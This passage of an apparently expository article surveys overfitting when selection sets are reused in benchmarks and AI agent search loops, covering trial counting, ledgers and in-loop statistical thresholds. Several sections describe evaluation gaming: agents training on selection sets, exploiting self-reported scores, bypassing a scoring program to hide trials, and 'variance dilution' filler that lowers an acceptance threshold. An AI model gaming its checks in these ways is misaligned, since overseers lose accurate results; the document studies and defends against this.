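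Sun and colleagues also tried a version of REUSE without the draft. In every round, it took the candidate with the best development score and tested it on the selection set. This version made fewer promotions per run than Bonferroni, 1.0 versus 1.3 with 2,000 examples and 3.3 versus 6.5 with 10,000. They don't report its final gain, but REUSE's advantage in the main comparison seems to come from the draft, since without the draft the rule was more conservative than Bonferroni. A Bonferroni rule with the same draft might have done just as well.

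The averages also don't show how much the REUSE runs differed. With 2,000 examples, four of them gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, more than any run of the other rules, while the remaining 26 averaged about 6.5. The draft may have helped the search reach programs that it could not reach through single edits, but four runs are too few to be sure.

In another follow-up, Sun and colleagues removed the selection-set test and promoted every draft that passed the screening. To make errors more likely, they cut the development data to 500 examples and passed any draft that showed a gain on them. Ten runs without the test produced six false promotions, the worst of which lowered accuracy by 0.56 points. Ten runs with the test produced none, and the test rejected all nine submitted drafts that were no better than the incumbent. The final gains were similar with and without the test, and even this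 weak screening had already removed most of the bad candidates.

### What the false promotions cost

Despite its false promotions, best-of-K produced final programs as good as REUSE's. With 2,000 examples, their average gains differed by 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.25. The selection-set score overstated best-of-K's final gain by only 0.43 points, whereas the majority vote overstated its accuracy by more than 15 points.

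One reason is that the false promotions were small mistakes. The worst of the 75 lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, and a typical run made only two or three of them alongside ten or eleven real improvements. The loop also had plenty of rounds to recover.

The candidates also had little room to overfit. Each was a standard prediction program with a handful of settings, such as the learning rate or the choice of input columns, and the proposer could change at most two settings at a time. No setting let it correct the prediction for a single example. The PACE-style results suggest that few candidates performed about as well as the incumbent. If every candidate in a run's 1,600 comparisons had been exactly as good as the incumbent, a 5% test would have passed about 80 of them, but the rule made four false promotions across all 30 runs.

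Best-of-K was therefore a reasonable choice in this experiment for a developer who wants only a good final program, as long as the reported gain is measured on fresh data. It would be riskier with candidates that can store answers to individual tasks, such as an agent that writes notes about the problems it has seen, because they can fit a selection set almost as closely as the contestant's answer sheets did.

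## Why do some heavily reused benchmarks stay reliable?

The forest-cover loop used the same examples for 200 rounds and still produced a good program. Public machine-learning benchmarks have stayed reliable under much heavier reuse. Tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and most researchers developed and tested their models on the same 50,000 images. Arora and Zhang (2021) note in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that the worst-case error after t adaptive trials on N examples grows in proportion to √(t/N), so a test set could become useless once researchers have tried more models than it has examples. Yet researchers who checked old benchmarks against new data found little of this error, which raises the question of whether every trial needs to be counted.

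### New photographs for old tests

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every published model they tested did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

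A score on 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point, so chance can't explain the fall. Either the models had overfitted the old images or the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models to separate these explanations. Newer models came after more years of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have made their scores fall further. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best newer model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since models close to 100% have little room to improve on the old, easier test.

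The models' ranking hardly changed. The top ImageNet model fell to third place, but its score matched the new leader's to one decimal place. When accuracy falls about equally for all models, a developer can still tell which of two models is better, but a reader who takes 83% as the rate at which the model will recognise new photographs will be misled.

Harder images probably caused scores to fall. Recht and colleagues paid workers to pick the photographs that matched each label, and built a second test set from the ones picked most often. Models scored 2 points higher on that set than on the original test, but 12 points lower on the main new set. The choice of which correctly labelled images to include can therefore move scores by 14 points. But this doesn't show which choice caused the fall, because workers picked the images in the main new set about as often as the original ones.

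Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting could also have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, which their comparison would not detect. Overfitting seems unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, since Arora and Zhang report that accuracy fell by a comparable amount for models designed before ImageNet existed.

### Thousands of submissions on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides cleaner evidence. It usually splits the test data at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for all the data without knowing which part each example is in. During the competition they see only their public scores, and the private scores decide the winner. Both parts are usually equally hard, so a public score clearly above the private one suggests overfitting.

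*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. In a speech-recognition contest, teams made 24,263 submissions against 3,171 public examples. The worst-case formula can't rule out severe overfitting there, yet the leading submissions scored about a point higher on the private data than on the public data. In another large contest, the leaders' public scores were about a point higher than their private scores. The contest with the most submissions had over 35,000 and showed little sign of overfitting, but the paper gives the size of its public test set as 249,344 examples in the main text and 696 in the appendix.

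The competitions did show some overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. In most of the largest competitions, they found more improbable gaps than chance would explain, especially among the top 10% of submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of examples, even a tiny gap is improbable.

Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger average gaps. One had 90 public examples, another had 100 private ones, and a third had 209 of each. A fourth used brain recordings from only seven people, and the fifth did not properly randomize its data split. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later survey of the site, also finds that public and private scores generally rise together, though with considerable variation.

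Rankings on Kaggle can change a lot even when scores barely do. If a hundred teams are within half a point of each other, ordinary noise in the private scores will reorder them. Roelofs and colleagues therefore did not use rank changes as evidence of overfitting. On ImageNet, scores fell a lot but the order changed little, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

### Choosing settings on the test set

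In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned models on test data, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and made two selections: the combination with the best score on separate validation data and the one with the best test score.

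Choosing on the test set raised the reported score, but in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs it made no difference, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings. For 20 of the 24 model-benchmark pairs in the main results, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The ranking of the models barely changed when Fregonara and colleagues tuned them all the same way.

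These results are reassuring about picking the best of 30 settings, but they are weak evidence about adaptive reuse, because the random search never used earlier scores to choose later settings. Comparing the inflation with the variation between runs also makes it look more harmless than it is, because averaging over many runs removes the variation but not the inflation.

### Few possible descriptions

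Reuse does limited damage partly because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Testing a near-copy of an earlier model therefore adds little chance of a lucky high score. Another possible reason, which Blum and Hardt proposed with the Ladder, is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements.

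A third explanation is that successful strategies are simple enough to describe briefly. A short description can't hold many facts about the particular examples in a selection set. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take one model, chosen without looking at the selection set. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its score on n examples is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²).
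2. Suppose the search must end in one of |M| possible descriptions, listed in advance, and that someone who has never seen the selection set can turn each description into a model. The probability that any of these models has a score off by more than ε is at most |M| times as large.
3. Set that probability equal to δ, the acceptable risk of error, and solve for ε:

ε = √( log(2|M|/δ) / (2n) )

This formula does not depend on the number of trials. A search that ends in a 20-bit description has picked one of about a million possible descriptions. With 5,000 examples and a 5% risk of error, its score is within 4.2 points of its true value, whether the search took a hundred trials or a billion. The majority vote of random answer sheets has no such protection, because specifying which of the 1,000 sheets to reverse takes 1,000 bits.

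Arora and Zhang applied this idea to ImageNet. They counted the bits needed to tell an expert how to rebuild a modern model, if the expert knew only what was known when the test set was created. ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, took 426 bits. Its measured error was 4.49%, and a version of the bound suited to low error rates puts its true error below 7.39% with 95% confidence. The 426 bits assume that the expert also knows AlexNet, whose design may have been independent of the test set. Without that assumption, the description takes 729 bits and the upper limit on the true error rises to 8.49%.

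The expert has to be asleep because later knowledge may contain information about the test set. For example, a technique may have become popular because it scored well on it, so the description must explain the technique in full instead of just naming it.

### An agent's strategy in 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the idea on AI research agents. An agent can start again with no memory of an earlier run, which a human researcher can't do. They used eight datasets, including census records, film reviews, photographs and ordinary text. Most of the selection sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. Each experiment had four steps:

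1. An *explorer* agent repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and received its score on the selection set. It could not see the examples themselves.
2. Each time the score reached a new best, a *compressor* agent read the record of the search and described the strategy in at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and again in at most 32.
3. A *reproducer* agent received only this description and the training data, and trained a model of its own.
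4. The researchers compared the two models' scores.

All the agents ran on Claude Opus. One description for CIFAR-10 listed the network's layers, the learning rate and a few other settings. The explorers reached 41 new bests, and the reproducer beat the explorer's score or came within 5% of it in 38 of them. The count was the same for 32 and 64 tokens. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and the other was on CIFAR-10.

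The 5% margin makes some of these successes easy. On the film reviews, reproducers with a blank description averaged 91.1%. A separate set of runs on the same data ended at 94.3%, which would put the passing threshold at 89.5%, so a reproducer that knew nothing about the strategy would probably have passed too. The results on synthetic gene data are more informative, since a blank description gave only 61.8% while the best models reached about 75%. In a language-modelling task, the explorer made about 30 unusual choices. Its performance held up under compression to 16 tokens but fell sharply at 8.

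The formal guarantee for these descriptions is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, the bound for a 32-token description allows an error of almost 20 points. Bertran and colleagues point out that the bound is pessimistic because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while the compressors wrote in a narrow technical shorthand. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model. Close agreement between the reproducer's and explorer's models suggests that the explorer's score is sound but doesn't prove it.

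### Only "improved" or "not improved"

In their other test, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer only whether each new model had beaten the best so far, which is one bit of feedback per trial. Over three runs on each of eight datasets, agents with this limited feedback matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw exact scores, on every dataset, when evaluated on fresh data.

Here the bound applies to the explorer's own models, and |M| is the number of possible feedback histories, which one can count much as REUSE does. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. To reach the j-th improvement within 50 trials, the other j − 1 improvements must fall somewhere among the remaining 49 trials, so there are at most C(49, j − 1) possible histories. Bertran and colleagues allowed seven improvements and divided the 5% risk equally among them, so δ is 0.05/7,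 or about 0.0071. With 5,000 examples, the first improvement has an uncertainty of

√( log(2 × 1 / 0.0071) / 10,000 ) = 0.024, or 2.4 points

For the seventh, there are about 14 million possible histories:

√( log(2 × 14,000,000 / 0.0071) / 10,000 ) = 0.047, or 4.7 points

| Improvement | Possible histories | Uncertainty, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
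| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The number of histories grows 14-million-fold, but the uncertainty only doubles because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the explorer saw exact scores, each of the 49 earlier trials could return any of 5,001 values, and the same calculation would allow an error of about 21 points. The agents that did see exact scores also showed no overfitting, so one-bit feedback improved the guarantee much more than it improved the results.

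A tighter version of the bound for classification tasks gave uncertainties of 0.6 to 2.5 points. Scores on the selection set and on fresh data actually differed by at most 1.9 points. If the intervals for an early and a late model don't overlap, the agent has made progress, apart from the 5% risk of error.

This guarantee applies to the scores, not to each promotion. Under the rule, any lead counts as an improvement, so false promotions can happen even with a large selection set. Sun and colleagues tested a greedy loop that made false promotions with 10,000 examples.

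### When agents can see the answers

If short descriptions explain the lack of overfitting, a score gained by memorising the selection set should disappear when a fresh agent rebuilds the model. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers full access to the selection set and told them to maximise the score by any means. They also made overfitting easier on several datasets, for example by cutting the CIFAR-10 selection set from 5,000 images to 200 and giving 10% of the images wrong labels.

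The explorers soon began to train on the selection set. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, they scored more than 10% better on it than on fresh data. At each of those 38, reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to match the explorer's score on the selection set, and their results tracked the fresh-data scores instead. They also failed at six of the other 64 checkpoints, so a failed reproduction is a good warning sign of overfitting but not proof of it.

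This was an extreme test, because training on the answers is much cruder than slowly adapting to scores, and a reproducer without the selection set can't copy it. The experiment also changed the instructions, the access and often the amount of data at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The results don't show whether rebuilding would expose an agent that had gained two or three points through thousands of honest trials.

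An agent may also know the answers before it starts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some language models can reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that are absent from their input. A few tokens could then be enough to retrieve a memorised solution, and Arora and Zhang's argument would fail because it assumes an expert who doesn't know the test set. Bertran and colleagues made most of their selection sets and fresh test sets by splitting public test data, so a model that had memorised the public answers would do well on both. They argue that memorisation doesn't explain their results, because the agents improved gradually and very short descriptions failed. Their synthetic gene data are better evidence, since they generated the data themselves and all four strategies passed on it.

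### Thirty-four trials can be too many

Ordinary searches can overfit quickly when the selection set is tiny. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent developed its methods on six models, and the researchers tested each method on a seventh. As the agent tried 34 candidate methods, the average error on the six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00. A single test model gives little evidence about the exact size of the error, but the improvement on the six models clearly did not carry over to the seventh.

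Agents in Kaggle-style competitions have a similar problem. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), earlier experiments found that choosing an agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would raise the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gap is luck in the test scores. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to reuse of the validation data and to agents exploiting their self-reported scores, which it says programming errors can also inflate.

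More detailed feedback also weakens the protection. Allouah and Duchi studied benchmarks that combine several tasks in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026). If a leaderboard shows only new records in the overall score, most submissions reveal almost nothing. If it also shows the task scores of any submission that no earlier one matches or beats on every task, many more submissions reveal something, because one with a mediocre overall score can still be the best at some combination of tasks.

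Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only overall records, the attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials on average. When the leaderboard revealed task scores, the rate rose to 95%. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. But many self-improving agents routinely receive task-by-task results, so experience with single-score leaderboards may not apply to them.

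The number of trials is therefore a poor measure of overfitting on its own:

| Search | Trials | Selection set | Result on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle speech-recognition contest | 24,263 | 3,171 examples | Leaders about 1 point better than their public scores |
| Majority vote of random answer sheets | 1,001 | 4,000 questions | 15.5 points worse |
| Methods for predicting a model's score | 34 | 6 models | Error of 4.00 points instead of 0.01 |

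The Kaggle contestants had thousands of examples, and the differences between good and bad speech-recognition methods were probably large compared with the noise. The contestants also tended to submit variations on familiar methods. In a search among weak trading signals, the real differences are small, and an agent that can read the selection set doesn't need a simple strategy. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that when agents design their own validation, overfitting may grow with the number of different validation methods rather than the number of submissions, but it doesn't test this.

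A developer with 50,000 examples, one overall score and large improvements can reasonably worry less about an incomplete count of trials. If there are only 40 tasks and the improvements are a point or two, the developer needs a complete count before trusting the winner's score, and also needs to know how similar the candidates were and what the proposer could learn from each result.

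## What counts as a trial, and can a search manipulate the count?

A loop might write 100 prompts, reject ten before scoring them, crash on five and run three others twice. Someone on the team may also have tried similar prompts on the same tasks last year. Before reporting a complete count, the developer has to decide which of these to include.

A trial is one scoring of one candidate on the selection set. In unclear cases, a scoring counts if luck in the score could have made the candidate the winner, or if the score could have influenced what the loop tried next.

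### The hard cases

Invalid proposals that the loop never scores don't count as trials, because a candidate without a score can't win by luck. In one of Gencay's searches, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 100 proposals and the system rejected 20 before scoring, 16 because they gave two features the same role and four because they were empty. The ledger should still list such proposals, so that a reader can check that they weren't rejected because of their performance.

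A crashed run counts if a person or the proposer saw part of its score. Otherwise a developer could stop every run that started badly, call it a crash and try again. If the candidate caused the crash, for example by running out of memory, the unfinished tasks count as failures and the candidate has a score. If a run crashed before its first task, there was no score for luck to affect, so only the restarted run counts as a trial. When a trial has no usable score, the developer can include it in the count but leave it out when calculating the spread of scores. Gençay did this for a few early trials, which could only make the threshold stricter.

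Exact duplicates don't count as trials if scoring always gives the same result, and the loop can refuse to score them. But if the agent's answers vary from run to run, scoring the same candidate again can produce a different score, so it counts as another trial. The agents that resubmitted unchanged methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment were adding trials.

The same reasoning applies to reruns with another random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Suppose these choices alone give a score a standard deviation of three points. Running three seeds and keeping the best raises the score by about 2.5 points on average through chance alone, so it counts as three trials. Averaging the three seeds, if that was the plan beforehand, avoids this bias and cuts the standard deviation to 1.7 points, so it can count as one trial.

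Each near duplicate counts as a full trial. A trading rule with a 21-day average is almost the same as one with a 20-day average, but it can still come out best by luck when the other doesn't. The developer can adjust for the similarity after counting the trials.

Candidates from an abandoned project count as trials if the team could have announced one of them instead of the current winner, or if their results shaped the current search. A team that tested 300 prompt edits in spring and 50 more on the same tasks in autumn should report 350, even if it renamed the project in between.

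Trials by colleagues follow the same rule. If five people each try 200 strategies on one price history and the firm sells the best, the firm ran 1,000 trials. At the same spread of scores, the best score expected from luck alone is 18% higher for 1,000 independent trials than for 200. Keeping one ledger for each dataset is therefore better than keeping one for each person.

Trials are hardest to count when an idea comes from published results, because other people selected it and nobody knows how many ideas they tried. Harvey, Liu and Zhu counted at least 316 factors that researchers had tested on share returns. If someone tests one more and treats it as the 317th, a Bonferroni correction raises the required t-ratio from 2.0 to about 3.8, and that count still omits unpublished failures. A better rule is for researchers to count their own trials, treat data from the published study's period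 as already used, and test the idea on later prices or in another market. If no such data exist, they can report how the conclusion changes under several assumed counts.

Candidates that the developer plants as demonstrations should be left out of the correction. If Gencay's strategy that used future prices had been in the ledger of the main hundred-candidate search, it would have widened the spread enough to raise the threshold from 1.21 to nearly 9, and no legitimate strategy could have passed.

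### One route to a score

In *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, López de Prado and Lewis (2018) write that researchers commonly hide, underreport or fail to track their trials, for reasons ranging from negligence to fraud.

Software can count trials without relying on anyone's memory, but only if every candidate must go through one scoring program. If an agent can read the selection set directly, it could score 1,000 candidates with its own code and submit only the best one to the official program. The ledger would then show one trial with an accurate score, and the correction would not account for the luck involved in picking the best of 1,000.

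The program that returns a score should therefore also write the ledger entry, and no other program that the agent controls should have access to the selection set. The scoring program should open the entry before scoring starts, so that a crash leaves a record. In Gencay's system, the agent can't write code, so it can't bypass the scoring program.

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built a similar safeguard for agents that do write code. The program that runs the tests is written in Haskell so that the compiler rejects any code that tests a hypothesis without updating the error budget. The budget limits the share of announced discoveries that are false. It starts with strict thresholds and relaxes them after each discovery. In a worked example, the second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass an ordinary 0.05 test but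 fails the budget's threshold of 0.0025. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, about 1% of discoveries were false with this method, compared with 41% when every hypothesis was tested at 0.05.

The compiler can't control what the agent's own code reads, so Sargsyan also built a sandbox whose file system leaves out the test data. In tests, generated code could not open the test data file even when given its exact location. However, the released version of the main program does not use the sandbox yet, and no sandbox of this kind can hide a public dataset that comes with a software library. Sargsyan gives each hypothesis its own test data, so the method does not solve the problem of loops that reuse one selection set.

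### What to write down

The corrections in earlier sections need different parts of the record, so a useful entry has to contain more than a score.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Trial number and starting time | Shows the order of trials and reveals gaps |
| Full text or code of the candidate | Lets others find duplicates and rebuild the winner |
| Parent version, and the feedback the proposer had seen | Shows how far earlier scores shaped the candidate |
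| Type of change | Helps to decide which trials belong in one family |
| Identity of the selection set, and the random seed | Shows whether two scores are comparable |
| Model, code revision and software versions | Allows others to repeat the scoring |
| Score, on the same measure for every trial | Gives the spread |
| Result for each task or trading day | Gives the correlations between trials |
| Outcome: scored, rejected unscored or crashed, with the reason | Lets others apply a different counting rule |
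| Threshold and decision at the time | Makes the search possible to audit |

Scoring every trial on the same measure is easy to neglect. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, exploratory work tripled the number of recorded trials to 1,620. Most of them had no Sharpe ratio, so the correction could use the new count, which raises the threshold by about 10%, but not the spread of the scores.

Gençay used the last row of the table for a *replay audit*. A separate program uses the recorded scores to recalculate every threshold and every decision to accept or stop. The results must match the search's original records to the last decimal place. All the audited searches passed.

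A replay audit checks the arithmetic but can't prove the ledger is complete. A dishonest developer could delete 50 trials, recalculate the later entries and produce a record that replays perfectly. Outside evidence makes this harder. Gençay reconciled the cost records with the model providers' bills, which came to about $160. An unexplained charge could point to missing runs. A developer can also regularly publish a *hash*, a short code computed from the ledger. If anyone later altered an earlier entry, the ledger would no longer match the published hash.

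### A hundred variants of one idea

A hundred variants of one trading rule don't amount to a hundred independent trials, because similar strategies tend to get lucky or unlucky together. The *effective number of trials* is the number of independent trials that would be as likely to produce a good result by luck.

*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) simulated 500 worthless strategies that were perfectly correlated. The winning strategy's score averaged 0.77 standard errors from zero. A formula that treated the 500 as independent trials predicted 3.27, while the same formula with the effective number of trials set to one predicted 0.75.

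Real searches are less extreme, and there are several ways to estimate the effective number. The *Kish size*, which comes from survey sampling, uses the average correlation ρ̄ between pairs of trials:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ̄)

With 100 trials, an average correlation of 0.05 gives an effective number of about 17, and a correlation of 0.5 gives two.

The *effective rank* comes from splitting all the strategies' returns into uncorrelated patterns and measuring how much of the variation each one explains (the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix). If six patterns explain nearly all the variation, the effective rank is close to six.

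The earlier figure of six to eight independent trials per hundred is Gençay's effective rank. The main results table in the same paper lists Kish sizes of 10 to 32 for the full-length searches. The two measures probably differ because the Kish formula uses the average correlation, in which positive and negative correlations cancel. Suppose a search contains two copies of a strategy and two copies of its opposite. All four follow a single pattern, so the effective rank is one. But their average correlation is −1/3, which makes the denominator of the Kish formula zero and the effective number infinite.

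An effective rank of one is also too low for that example. The better of a strategy and its opposite has an average lead of 0.8 standard deviations, about the same as the best of three independent trials. So neither measure gives exactly the right number of trials for the threshold. The choice between them affects the threshold, which the next table shows for a search whose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5.

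| How the 100 trials are counted | K(N) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| At face value | 2.53 | 1.27 |
| As 32 independent trials | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| As 10 | 1.57 | 0.79 |
| As 7 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

López de Prado and Lewis count groups of similar strategies instead. Their algorithm turns correlations into distances, tries different numbers of clusters and keeps the grouping with the clearest separation. It then combines the strategies in each cluster into one portfolio and measures the spread of the portfolios' Sharpe ratios. The count and the spread then both describe these portfolios, whereas in the table above only the count changes. In simulations with 20 to 160 return series and a known number of groups, the algorithm often found the right number. Real strategies may not fall into such clear groups.

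*Equity Strategy Backtesting* estimates the effective number of trials from the strategies' settings, which is less direct because two very different settings can produce the same trades.

### Moving the threshold inside the search

The deflated Sharpe ratio and similar corrections come after the search, when the developer has already spent the budget. Gençay moved the correction into the loop. After each trial, the system recalculates the deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold from the number of trials so far, N, and the variance of their annual Sharpe ratios, V:

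threshold = √V × K(N)

The loop accepts a new candidate only if it beats both the best score so far and the current threshold. If the accepted candidate does not pass the final threshold at the end, the search reports "no certifiable discovery."

Gençay wrote down the settings, comparisons and main measure before any run, and automated tests checked that the settings stayed the same. Each search could try up to 100 candidates. The main measure, the selected strategy's Sharpe ratio on fresh data, doesn't depend on the threshold being tested.

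The audit covered 53 searches, 37 with the threshold (gated) and 16 without it (ungated). All 16 ungated searches reported a strategy, as they were bound to, while 36 of the 37 gated searches reported no certifiable discovery. The table covers the direct comparisons. The other 21 gated searches varied the stopping rule, the feedback or the form of the threshold, and none certified a discovery.

| Data and model | Searches of each kind | Median fresh Sharpe ratio, ungated | Gated searches that certified a strategy | Median fresh Sharpe ratio, gated |
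|---|---|---|---|---|
| American shares, GPT-4.1 | 5 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.04 |
| American shares, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Exchange-traded funds, GPT-4.1 | 3 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Shares with company accounts, GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |

When a gated search certified nothing, the last column includes the strategy it would otherwise have kept. Gençay added the searches with company accounts after fixing the protocol and treats them as exploratory.

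In all 53 searches, the 95% confidence interval for the fresh Sharpe ratio included zero. The single certified strategy had a ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. These intervals typically extend 0.9 in each direction, so they rule out only large advantages. The strategies based on company accounts may be good, and the gate may have wrongly rejected them. Gençay didn't plant any strategy known to be good, so the experiment can't measure how often the gate rejects good strategies.

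The 37 gated searches are also far from 37 independent tests. They used the same few datasets, and Claude repeatedly selected identical strategies.

The threshold is the average best score of N worthless candidates, so the best of about 100 independent worthless candidates should exceed it in roughly 43% of searches. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain why so few strategies passed. Gençay's threshold was stricter in practice, probably because Gençay counted similar strategies separately and because many candidates lost money after costs, while the formula assumes an average of zero. Worthless strategies could pass much more often in a search with more varied candidates. The winner of Gençay's earlier hundred-candidate search did badly on fresh data, but it would have passed because its Sharpe ratio of 1.69 was above the threshold of 1.21.

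Each search also started a new ledger of trials. Gençay reported all 37 searches, but a developer who ran the same searches and announced only the certified strategy would have to pool about 3,500 trials. If the spread stayed the same, that would raise the threshold by about 40%.

### Stopping early

A threshold inside the loop can also be used to stop the search early. Gençay tested a rule that ends the search once the threshold has been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. All three searches with this rule stopped after eight or nine trials, about a twelfth of the usual number, and cost roughly $0.10 each instead of $1.80. They certified nothing, which was also true of nearly all the full-length searches.

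The saving is real, but the experiment can't show what such a rule would miss. When Gençay applied the rule to the recorded searches, it stopped them after at most 16 candidates. These records should include the search that eventually certified a strategy. When good candidates are rare, stopping that early could end a search before it finds one.

Another rule gave each search a budget of 100 units, subtracted one unit per trial and added 20 for each accepted candidate. It did not stop any of the three searches early. Each had one candidate accepted, which later failed the final check, and all three continued to the limit of 100 candidates.

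### How mediocre candidates lower the threshold

More trials should make the threshold stricter, but Gençay found that a search can lower it by adding candidates with average scores. The proof is short:

1. Take a ledger of N trials whose scores have variance V. By definition, the squared distances from the average score add up to (N − 1)V.
2. Add one trial with exactly the average score. The sum of squared distances doesn't change, but the divisor for the variance goes from N − 1 to N. The standard deviation therefore falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N).
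3. The count factor K(N) grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so it rises by a fraction of only about 1/(2N ln N).
4. The threshold is the product of the two, so its net change is about −(1/(2N)) × (1 − 1/ln N). This is negative for any ledger with at least three trials.

With 100 trials, adding a candidate that scores exactly the average reduces the standard deviation by 0.5% and raises the count factor by about 0.1%, so the threshold falls by about 0.4%. Gençay calls this effect *variance dilution*. At this count, any candidate that scores within about 0.9 standard deviations of the average lowers the threshold.

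Suppose a search has made 100 trials whose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, and its best strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1.1. The threshold is 1.27, so the strategy fails. The search then adds 100 slight variations on another strategy, all with average Sharpe ratios. The standard deviation falls by 29%, to 0.35, while K(N) rises by only 9%, from 2.53 to 2.77. The new threshold is 0.98, about 23% lower, and the original best strategy now passes even though it hasn't changed.

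New candidates as varied as the old ones would not have this effect on average, because their scores would be just as spread out. The formula goes wrong because it counts near copies as new evidence of how much scores vary.

Gençay also tested whether a language model would take advantage of this if it could see the threshold. With the ordinary threshold, 69% of candidates were near duplicates when the model saw it and 65% when it did not. With a threshold that could never fall, the rate was 64%. This is the predicted pattern, but it is weak evidence that the model manipulated anything. Gençay ran only three searches of each kind, all with GPT-4.1, and the difference disappeared under a looser definition of a near duplicate.

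### Two defences

The first defence is a minimum for the variance, fixed before the search starts. Gençay set it at 0.12, based on eight earlier searches. Once the variance reaches that minimum, more filler can only raise the threshold. But this gives little protection when the scores start widely spread. In the worked example, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.124, so the minimum of 0.12 never applies and the search gets the full 23% reduction in its threshold.

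The second is a threshold that can rise but never fall, so filler can't lower it. But one extreme score, or an unusually wide spread among the first few trials, can make it permanently stricter.

Even this threshold leaves the search with a small incentive to produce filler. Once the search has accepted a candidate, an unusual new strategy might score extremely well or badly, which could permanently raise the threshold and make the accepted candidate fail the final check. A mediocre variation on an existing candidate is safer, but its benefit is limited because it still uses up a trial and can't become the new best candidate. A high rate of near duplicates in the ledger would reveal this behaviour. Refusing exact duplicates doesn't prevent it, because a slight change to one setting makes a candidate count as new.

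In a stress test, Gençay replayed twelve real sequences of trials and inserted 30 mediocre near duplicates after the search had begun:

| Threshold | Median change while the filler was added | Sequences in which a candidate was accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.18 | 4 of 12 |
| With a minimum variance | −0.05 | 1 of 12 |
| Never falls | No fall in any sequence | 1 of 12 |

The attack succeeded against the ordinary threshold every time. With the early-stopping rule, every search ended before the filler was due, so the attack never took place. Under the budget rule, the filler used more of the budget than it gained in extra rewards, though a larger budget could change that. The filler was scripted, so the test shows that the manipulation works, but not that language models would attempt it.

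### Why the effective number stays outside the loop

Gençay warns that correcting for near duplicates by using the effective number of trials in the threshold would make manipulation easier. Near duplicates raise the average correlation, which lowers the Kish size and therefore K(N). They also shrink the spread, so both parts of the threshold fall. If the loop instead counts every trial in full, K(N) rises with each near duplicate and offsets some of the fall caused by the smaller spread.

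In the worked example, suppose the first 100 trials have an average correlation of 0.05, which makes the effective number 17 and the threshold 0.91. The 100 added variations have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and 0.05 with the rest. Adding this filler reduces the effective number to 3.6 and lowers the threshold by 62%, to 0.35, instead of by 23%.

Gençay therefore calculates the effective number only after the search has ended, when it can't affect any decision. Using it instead of the face-value count would have lowered the thresholds by 0.19 to 0.36.

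Counting clusters may be harder to exploit, since 100 filler variations on one strategy should form a single cluster. If the original trials formed 17 clusters, they would add an eighteenth and lower the threshold by less than 2%. But López de Prado and Lewis designed their method for use after a search, and an agent that knew how the clusters were formed might find ways to merge them.

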